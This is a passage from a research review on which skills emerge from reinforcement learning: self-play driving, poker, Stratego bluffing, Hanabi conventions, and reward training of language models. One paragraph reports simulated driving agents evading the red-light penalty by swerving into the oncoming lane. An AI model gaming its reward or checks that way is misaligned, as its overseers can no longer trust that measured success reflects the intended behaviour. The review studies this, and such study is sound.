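As training progressed, the researchers saw vehicles take turns merging, clear gridlocks, negotiate junctions without traffic lights and make multi-point turns to avoid an obstruction. They tested merging on a road where an accident blocks all lanes but one. After a billion training steps, counted across all agents, only cars already near the open lane got through, but after 100 billion, every car did so reliably.

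The designers helped with some of these skills more than others. The policy changed its route when an obstruction appeared 156 metres ahead, but its map already listed the distance to the next goal from points along the road. The designers had computed those distances with a standard route-finding algorithm. The policy is patient at junctions partly because they switched off the time penalty for stationary vehicles to encourage waiting. They also limited red lights to ten seconds in training, so that running one would not bring more reward than waiting.

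Merging in turn is the clearest unrewarded sub-skill here. The reward has no term for letting another car in, so the agents had to find an arrangement that kept everyone moving without collisions. Good driving in a bottleneck may require merging in turn, so the behaviour is weak evidence that the network represents anything like taking turns.

### Which traffic rules appear without a reward

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained agents with a similar reward on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested individual traffic rules. In 127 of 128 scenarios where a car started in the wrong lane for a turn, it changed lanes before turning. This behaviour probably follows from the waypoints and the lane rewards.

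The agents learned to settle who goes first at a junction, but apparently not by the rule that human drivers use. The researchers set up 63 scenarios in which a car on a main road and one on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a line marking where its driver should give way, but the reward did not depend on it. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one scenario.

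Pedestrians had no reward term of their own either. When one was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of cases. When one was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and driving behind as yielding. Driving behind someone avoids a collision, but few human drivers would call it giving way. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths and never hesitated, which would have made this manoeuvre safer than it is on a real street.

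Some agents avoided the red-light penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and passing beside the stop line, which covered only the lane entering the junction. This manoeuvre accounted for 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined on CARLA. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently.

These agents were much weaker than Gigaflow's. The better-studied of the two models scored 29 on CARLA's standard test routes, where Gigaflow's policy scored 93. It had about a tenth as many parameters and trained on 57 years of driving, so some of the missing rules might appear with more training. More training seems less likely to fix the stop lines, because the reward doesn't favour the human rule over any other rule that prevents collisions.

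Other researchers have responded by adding guidance. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a small amount of human driving data. *SHRED* (2026) still uses no demonstrations but gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different rewards and ways of moving, whereas Gigaflow's pedestrians move like very small cars.

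*DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car in simulated traffic with a self-play version that also controlled up to ten of the other cars. Self-play gave no consistent advantage across six evaluations, even with twice as many training updates. A policy may therefore learn much of ordinary driving from the reward and the road, with little need for opponents that improve. The comparison does not cover the blocked-road merges in which Gigaflow's agents had to adapt to each other.

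### What remains after subtracting the help

| System | Rewarded directly | Other help from designers | Appeared without its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Captures, pick-ups, returns and tags, with evolved weights | Whether each event is good or bad; reward prediction; flag display | Waiting in the opponents' base; following a teammate |
| Simulated football | Goals; following, dribbling, shooting and target kicks in drills | Recordings of human movement | Choosing when to pass; dividing the work |
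| Robot football | Scoring, approaching the ball, getting up | Two separately trained policies to learn from | Blocking; anticipating the ball |
| Gigaflow | Goals, safety, comfort, lane-keeping, progress and red lights | Maps, route distances, varied and erratic drivers | Merging in turn; clearing gridlock |
| Driving in Tartu | Most of the same terms | City map, waypoints, pedestrians on fixed paths | Settling who goes first; passing behind pedestrians; evading the red-light penalty |

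The weak reading of "reward is enough" holds in every row, since each system learned something useful that its reward did not list. The strong reading fails for the two systems with the most complex bodies or images, at least as their designers trained them. Simulated football relied on human movements and drills, and in capture the flag the agent learned nothing from the result alone. Gigaflow needed no human driving data, but its designers used people's knowledge of driving in the lanes, the comfort limits and the red-light penalty.

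The skills in the last column are mostly timing and positioning, such as when to pass, where to wait and who goes first. They depend on what other agents do, which agents readily encounter in play but designers find hard to write into a reward. The agents learned these skills only as far as their own reward required. For example, a car that drives behind a pedestrian avoids the collision penalty and gains nothing more by stopping.

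Removing the lane rewards would be a good test of this. If the agents still kept to one side of the road, they would have produced a traffic rule that nobody supplied. Since left and right work equally well, they should then keep left in some training runs and right in others.

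## Poker, Stratego and Hanabi: bluffing, signals and private conventions

Games with hidden information help to separate behaviour that any good player must adopt from arbitrary agreements, like driving on the left. For the smallest of these games, mathematicians can calculate the best strategy exactly, including how much bluffing it requires.

### A bluff worked out on paper

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, has two players and three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player pays an ante of 1 and gets one card. The opener either checks, which costs nothing, or bets 1. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose the pot, or call by paying 1, and then the higher card wins. After a check, the second player can also check, and then the higher card wins. If the second player bets 1 instead, the opener has to fold or call.

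In one equilibrium, the opener always bets with the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack. Betting with the jack is a pure bluff, since it cannot win if the opponent calls. If the second player holds the queen, the opener is equally likely to have been dealt the jack or the king. The opener bets the jack only a third of the time, so the chance that a bet is a bluff is (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 1/4. Calling risks 1 to win 3 (the two antes and the bet), so on average it earns 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0, the same as folding.

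The opener's bluff breaks even too if the second player always calls with the king and calls a third of the time with the queen. The bluff loses 1 against a king. Against a queen, it wins the two antes two-thirds of the time and loses 1 otherwise, for an average gain of 1. The second player could profit by calling with every queen if the opener bluffed more often, or save money by folding every queen if the opener bluffed less but still bet every king.

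The opener in Kuhn poker does not need to bluff, though. In another equilibrium, the opener never bets first and still loses an average of 1/18 per hand. The second player does need to bluff, because its only equilibrium strategy includes betting with a jack one time in three after a check.

### Bluffing from a table

Counterfactual regret minimisation finds such strategies by self-play. It keeps a table with a row for every situation in which a player has to choose, described by the player's own card and the bets so far. Kuhn poker needs 12 rows. In each row, the method records a total regret for each action *a*:

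R(a) = Σ (vₜ(a) − v̄ₜ)

Here vₜ(a) is what the action would have earned in round t against the opponent's current strategy, and v̄ₜ is what the player's current mixture of actions earned. In the next round, the player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. The method also weights each row by how often the cards and the opponent's play lead to it, but this weight is constant for the opener's first decision.

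This example follows the row for an opener with the jack and counts winnings from after the antes. In round 1, both players choose each option half the time. Betting earns 0.5 on average, because the opponent folds half the time, and checking earns −0.25. The mixture earns 0.125, so the regrets are +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. In round 2, the opener always bets with the jack, but the second player has also learned from round 1 and now always calls with a queen or king. The bluff loses 1, while checking and then folding would have lost nothing. This adds 1 to the regret for checking, bringing the totals to 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for checking, so in round 3 the opener bluffs 37.5% of the time.

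The strategies keep changing from round to round, but their average approaches an equilibrium. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why in their review of such methods. Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the limit, neither player could have done better with some other fixed strategy.

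The finished player looks up its row and picks an action at random with the listed probabilities. It doesn't estimate what the opponent holds or believes. During training, the method does weight the opponent's possible cards by how often the opponent would bet with them, but its inventors wrote that calculation into the update rule, so the player did not have to learn it.

Such tables can become very large, but Perolat and colleagues report that, with compression, researchers have applied them to games with up to 10¹⁴ situations. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used a version of the method to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker that people play competitively. Against their solution, even a perfect counter-strategy would win less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand.

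Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019), which beat professionals at two-player and six-player no-limit hold'em respectively, also built their basic strategies by regret minimisation on simplified versions of the game, then refined them by search during play. Neither used a neural network. The search tracked the probability of each hidden hand, so the programs worked with beliefs, but their designers had supplied the procedure for calculating them.

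Dharna and colleagues report that Libratus won with aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot) that were not part of top-level poker at the time. They count this among the evidence that reward-driven programs can create new knowledge. This is good evidence that the strategy did not come from human players, but it is not evidence that the program learned a concept, because a table can contain a strategy that nobody has thought of.

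### Bluffs and sacrifices in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When one piece moves onto another, both players see both pieces, and the lower-ranking one comes off the board. The highest piece is the 10, but the spy beats it if the spy attacks first. There are far too many possible arrangements to store in a table, so a program has to use a neural network or something similar, which could in principle contain a concept of what the opponent knows.

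DeepNash, DeepMind's program from 2022, learned by self-play without human games or search. Simple self-play in such games tends to go in circles, because each strategy is a reply to the last. To prevent this, Perolat and colleagues subtracted

η log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

from the reward for an action, where π is the current policy, π_ref is a reference policy, and η sets the size of the penalty. With η = 0.2, an action that the reference chooses 10% of the time and the player now chooses 40% of the time costs 0.2 × ln 4, or about 0.28. The opponent's deviations earn the player a corresponding bonus. Once the strategy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats. These terms steady the learning but do not reward any kind of bluff.

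Perolat and colleagues illustrate DeepNash's bluffs with positions from games against people:

- It chased an 8 with an unrevealed scout, a weak piece, as if the scout were the 10. The opponent tried to take it with the spy and lost the spy.
- It moved its real 10 in a way that looked like a bluff. The opponent attacked with an 8 and lost it.
- It brought a scout close to the opponent's 10 as if it were the spy, which helped it capture a 5 a few moves later.

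DeepNash also gives up material to keep its pieces secret. In one position, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave the move zero probability, probably because capturing would have revealed the 9. In another, it had lost a 7 and an 8, but its opponent had identified none of its remaining pieces and had revealed five high-ranking pieces of its own. DeepNash's value function still gave 0.403, or a winning chance of about 70%, and it won the game.

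That value suggests the network takes hidden information into account. But its input already marks which types each piece, including DeepNash's own, could still be given the public evidence, so the network did not have to work out what it had revealed. Perolat and colleagues say they use words like "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, as a human observer might. Guinness writes in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that the researchers recognise that such words may refer to mental states DeepNash cannot have.

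The Stratego program DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, but most of the strongest players had left the site by then, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing most of its games against the highest-ranked players it faced. Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

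Players said that Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than people do and uses others that people consider too risky. It also moves in ways that make its pieces hard to identify, and takes gambles that people find arrogant. As with DeepNash, these observations describe behaviour.

Ataraxos has an explicit estimate of the hidden pieces, but reward did not produce it. After self-play, the researchers trained a separate belief network to predict the opponent's pieces, using games in which the right answers were known. The program's search draws possible arrangements from this network. The program's rating was 2218 with the network, 2148 with beliefs based on random play instead, and 2095 without any search. The first two ratings have slightly overlapping margins of error, so the benefit of the learned beliefs is uncertain. Without search or a belief network, the policy beat three of the four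 top-ranked players at Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side.

Even that policy receives estimates of beliefs as input. These give the probability that each of the opponent's pieces is of each type, assuming random arrangements and moves, and the same calculation from the opponent's point of view. A probe that found a rough estimate of the opponent's beliefs might therefore only be recovering the input. Nobody appears to have published such a probe for either program. A useful one would compare positions with the same pieces unrevealed but different histories, for example one in which a scout has just chased an 8 as if the scout were the 10. If the network represents what a good opponent would conclude, the decoded belief should change with the history, and altering that belief in the network should change the next move.

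### Reading hidden cards from a network

*IRumAI* (2026) describes a rummy agent trained by reinforcement learning. Over 6,000 games, a linear probe predicted the opponent's cards from 256 activations of the agent's policy network. The probe's 13 most likely cards included 9.9 percentage points more of the opponent's hand than card counting did, which treats all unseen cards as equally likely. The activations therefore carry information from the opponent's draws and discards.

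This makes the opponent's cards partly readable but does not show that the agent uses the estimate. A probe on an untrained network would be a stronger comparison than card counting, because such a probe could also draw on the history of play. Guessing what an opponent holds is also simpler than guessing what the opponent thinks about one's own cards, and the second kind of guess is what would make a bluff deceptive in the human sense.

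Probes can find similar information in a network that has never been rewarded for winning. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict the text of two million simulated poker hands. Probes identified the type of hand, such as a pair, with about 98% accuracy, and their estimates of its chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with the simulated values. But the more accurate probes were small neural networks that worked best in the earliest layers, so they may have done much of the calculation themselves. The simulated players also based their bets partly on the chance of winning, which put that information into the training text.

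### Private signals in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which all players share one score. They try to build five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. Hints are limited, and each one points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Three wrongly played cards end the game.

In Hanabi, a hint can carry more than its literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that two agents that train together can settle on hinting "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", which works well as long as both know the code. The Hanabi version of Ataraxos averages 24.65 points in two-player games with copies of itself, but that score does not measure how well it would play with other partners.

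In a two-player game such as poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium strategies from different training runs still form an equilibrium when paired. In Kuhn poker, for example, an opener who learned to bluff and one who learned never to bet first both lose 1/18 per hand on average to an equilibrium opponent. In a cooperative game such as Hanabi, two pairs can each be in a perfect equilibrium and still fail when they exchange partners.

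Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured this failure in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* by training 12 agents with each of four methods. They scored each agent with its training partner and in cross-play, where it plays with agents from the other runs.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
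| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one mismatch, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction is an extra training target that has the agent predict whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard. It brings a large improvement, which suggests that agents rely less on private codes when designers encourage them to work out what their cards are.

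### How other-play changes the outcome

Hu and colleagues explain other-play with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 with its training partner, but it averages only 1/9 with a separately trained agent that settled on one of the nine at random. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can distinguish from the rest.

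Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the score of the two partners' policies together. Other-play instead maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so choosing one of them earns 1/9 in training too, and the 0.9 lever wins. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, which gives 5! = 120 relabellings. In each training game, the two agents get different random ones. What one agent sends as "blue" may reach the other as "red", so a code tied to a particular colour stops working and the reward no longer supports it.

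Some private codes survive other-play training. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours does not change this meaning, but a new partner still has no way of guessing it.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of the same method, so doing well with similar programs does not guarantee doing well with people. To test how well agents play with people, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides stand-ins for human partners, built by imitating more than 100,000 human games and then adding reinforcement learning.

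Other-play requires someone to list the game's symmetries beforehand. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) get a similar effect by rewarding randomness. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C. They score 2 if both choose A or both choose B, −2 if one chooses A and the other B, and 1 if either chooses C. Separate self-play runs settle on A or B, so players from different runs average 0 when paired. A large enough bonus for randomness stops an early preference for A or B from growing. The players then choose C most often, and A and B equally often. If each always picks its most probable action after training, both choose C and score 1.

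Forkel and colleagues prove that, if the bonus is large enough, an idealised version of training reaches the same policy from any starting point. In Hanabi, a standard learning method with a large bonus did better in cross-play than all earlier specialised methods. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree led to extremely poor play.

All of these tests compare runs of the same program, but real strangers would also have different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the details of an other-play program for Yokai and kept the 11 versions that played adequately. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, so the details hardly mattered. Since the same team wrote all the versions, programs written by independent teams might differ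 more.

### Compulsory skills and accidents of training

Training several times is the obvious way to test whether strong play in a game requires a behaviour. DeepNash and Ataraxos, which learned by different methods, both usually surround their flag with bombs but sometimes leave it open. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on DeepNash, also considers the occasional open flag good play because it keeps opponents guessing. This agreement suggests that the game rewards the mixture. The meaning of "blue" in Hanabi, by contrast, varies from run to run, much as separate AlphaZero runs preferred different replies to the same chess opening. Other-play removed most of these colour codes while lowering the self-play score only from 23.97 to 23.93 points, so a high score did not depend on them.

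A private signal is better evidence than a compulsory bluff that the agents learned something of their own, because nobody could work out from Hanabi's rules that "blue" means the leftmost card. The signal also clearly affects behaviour, because the partner acts on it. But the agents may have learned only a rule linking a hint to an action, which a table could also store and which is useless with a partner that learned a different rule.

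Agreement between runs can also come from the training method. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents tend to hint a card's number to mean that the partner should play it. To train an agent that used colours in the same way, the researchers had to add 0.25 points of reward for every colour hint, then remove the bonus and continue training, and even then the results varied between runs. Other-play shuffles colours but not numbers, which makes numbers the more reliable signal during training, so strong play in Hanabi may not require a preference for number hints.

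## Language models trained by reward: new skills or skills already present

A Hanabi agent starts self-play with random weights, so it must have learned its private signals during self-play. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions, proofs and people correcting their own mistakes. Human data is therefore hardest to rule out as the source of a skill in language models.

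### Rewarding correct answers

Developers first train the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text collected mostly from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model then gets questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, and typically receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each token counts as an action, so the reasoning corresponds to the moves of a game and the answer to its result.

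Unlike self-play, this arrangement doesn't adjust the difficulty to the learner. A model that never solves a maths problem gets a reward of 0 every time and learns nothing from it. The first successes come from what the model learned in pretraining. Some researchers also train language models against themselves to keep the difficulty at the right level.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, describes training the model by reward directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first training it on worked solutions chosen for the purpose. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format.

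For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gave response i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where rᵢ is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. Suppose that 4 responses are correct and all have the right format. The correct ones then score +1.73 and the others −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more probable. If all 16 are wrong, every score is 0 and the question teaches the model nothing.

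Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The base model's training data ran to July 2024, after the competition, so the model could have seen the problems. Guo and colleagues removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, but acknowledge that this method misses paraphrases. A Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff is a better test. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant built on the same base model, scored 43.2%.

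The model's responses also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In what the researchers call an "aha moment", an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through its algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and began again.

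The prompt, which told the model to reason before answering, and the longer responses explain part of this change. A longer response contains more of most words, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that the model checks a larger share of its steps. At step 8,200, the researchers also doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The surge in "wait" began at about the same time.

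Guo and colleagues also disclose that the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models and a large amount of written reasoning. They think this data allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones, a view close to what the sceptics argue.

### Self-checking before any reward

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for the aha moment in DeepSeek-V3-Base itself. They gave it and several other base models 500 competition problems and searched the responses for self-reflection, using keywords and a second language model. Nearly all the models produced some, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in a problem about Pascal's triangle. R1-Zero's responses contained self-reflection more often, but responses with self-reflection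 were not necessarily more accurate.

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces "wait" back through the stages of a base model's training and compares reinforcement learning from base models with and without the word. It treats one well-known report of "wait a moment" emerging during reinforcement learning as an isolated case. It also reviews a 2026 report of self-verification emerging in a model with around a trillion parameters, but notes that the report does not give the base model's rate of self-verification. Without that rate, it is impossible to tell whether the behaviour was new or had only become more common.

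Liu and colleagues offer another explanation for the longer responses. The form of GRPO they analyse divides each response's influence on training by its length. A wrong response with a score of −0.58 gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so responses can grow without the reasoning improving. When the researchers removed the division, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer.

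They also found that a base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when given only the question, 23.8% with four worked examples, and 0.0% with DeepSeek's prompt. If training started with DeepSeek's prompt, much of the apparent gain would be ability the model already had but did not show with that prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several studies of reinforcement learning, arguing that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without further training.

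### Adding the habits by hand

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested whether such habits matter by giving them to a model that lacked them. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small base models started with similarly low scores. After the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

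Before any training by reward, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked (abandoned a failing approach) more often than Llama. The researchers therefore trained Llama briefly on Countdown examples that showed these habits, written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. This worked equally well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, so Llama had not simply copied correct solutions. Examples of the same length but filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30–35% accuracy. Continuing Llama's pretraining on web pages selected for the habits also let it match Qwen.

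This is much better evidence than counting words, because the researchers changed the habits and observed the effect on learning. When Llama started with four habits, training by reward strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The reward therefore selected the useful habits from those the examples had supplied. Llama might still have developed backtracking without the examples in a longer run, since training lasted only 250 steps.

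### Solving a problem once in many attempts

A base model may be able to solve a problem that it usually gets wrong. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that is right 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of 99.4%.

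Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better when given a single attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

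Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 99.4% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a training run where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% and pass@256 steadily fell.

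Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results followed the same pattern on programming problems, where guessing is almost useless because a program has to pass many tests.

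The researchers also claim that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's own more typical responses. But this test used only two problems, and a decisive step that the base model would rarely take can have little effect on the average. In a response of 1,000 tokens, one step that the base model would take one time in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

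A high pass@k is weaker evidence that a model already has a skill when k is larger. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Similarly, a chess program choosing at random among 30 legal moves each turn would play a particular series of 40 winning moves about once in 10⁵⁹ attempts, but that doesn't show it can play chess. A base model that succeeds within 128 or 1,024 attempts needs far fewer, so it is fair to say that it already had the ability in some form. Even so, a model becomes far more useful when its success rate on a problem rises from one in 1,000 attempts to one in two.

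Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result. Researchers at Nvidia tested this in *ProRL* (2025) by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They reported that it beat its starting model over a wide range of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, including on tasks where the starting model never succeeded. This is good evidence that the starting model's abilities do not set a fixed limit on what training by reward can achieve. But the starting model had already learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so the result does not show what reward can achieve without such examples.

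*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. In its method, a teacher guides the model on problems at the edge of the model's ability, and reinforcement learning then consolidates what the model has learned. The teacher may therefore have supplied the new reasoning. Yue and colleagues had found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, raises pass@k at every k they tested.

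### Gains from random rewards

If a model improves when its reward carries no information, the improvement must come from something it already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several useless or misleading rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
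| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Presenting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards should mostly cancel out, because a response is as likely to get a positive score as a negative one. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved too far, say 20%, from its earlier value. A token with probability 0.9 cannot rise by 20%, because that would exceed 1, so the rule never stops its increases, but it does stop decreases below 0.72. On balance, the random pushes make common tokens more common, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. Qwen tended to reason in the style of program code, which seems to have suited these problems.

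Other researchers suspect that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first part of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that did not overlap with the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the useless rewards switch the model from working out answers to recalling stored ones.

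Memorisation probably does not explain every case. Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help on uncontaminated data too. According to the review, researchers on this side of the dispute also found gains outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping effect too small to explain them. In the original study, by contrast, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. The studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to.

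In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an intermediate version of OLMo 2 on random tokens in place of questions and assigned each reward by coin toss. When the random tokens came with an instruction to solve the maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training must have drawn out an ability the model already had from pretraining. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

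Random rewards are a valuable control. A chess program that starts with random weights would not learn to play if its rewards were random, so its improvement in self-play has to come from the results of its games. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate than the full gain of how much the model learned from whether its answers were right, though the two runs may have improved in different ways.

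### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues responded to the sceptics with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which tests whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it has learned only separately. They used made-up functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g writes it twice, then f turns "abc" into "cba" and g(f("abc")) is "cbacba". The model first learned the functions one at a time, and the researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to combinations of two.

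The model learned to work out pairs it had not trained on, and combinations of more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. The functions were artificial, so the model could hardly have memorised the combinations in pretraining, but it had seen people apply one operation after another in mathematics and programming. The study is therefore good evidence that reward taught the model to combine these functions, but not that the model invented the idea of combining functions.

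Results on more realistic problems depend on what the training includes. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reward on two separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem needed a new kind of strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on chains of two problems, in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems only, this raised accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 70.1% to 80.4% for one with 14 billion.

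*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds the same asymmetry. Training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. This fits the Hex agent, which learned thoroughly only what affected its results. A model isn't rewarded for combining skills if each training problem needs only one.

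Even rewarding models for solving combined problems may not be enough to teach them a new skill. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that could do single calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, and were then rewarded for solving chains of three to five. It reports large gains when the earlier training had included examples of two-step chains, and none when it had not. This is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, possibly because chains of three to five were too hard to start with. If a model solves a chain once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses to the same question will contain a success for only about one question in 600. Pairs of simple functions would produce successes much sooner. Training both models on the same range of chain lengths, starting with two, would test this explanation.

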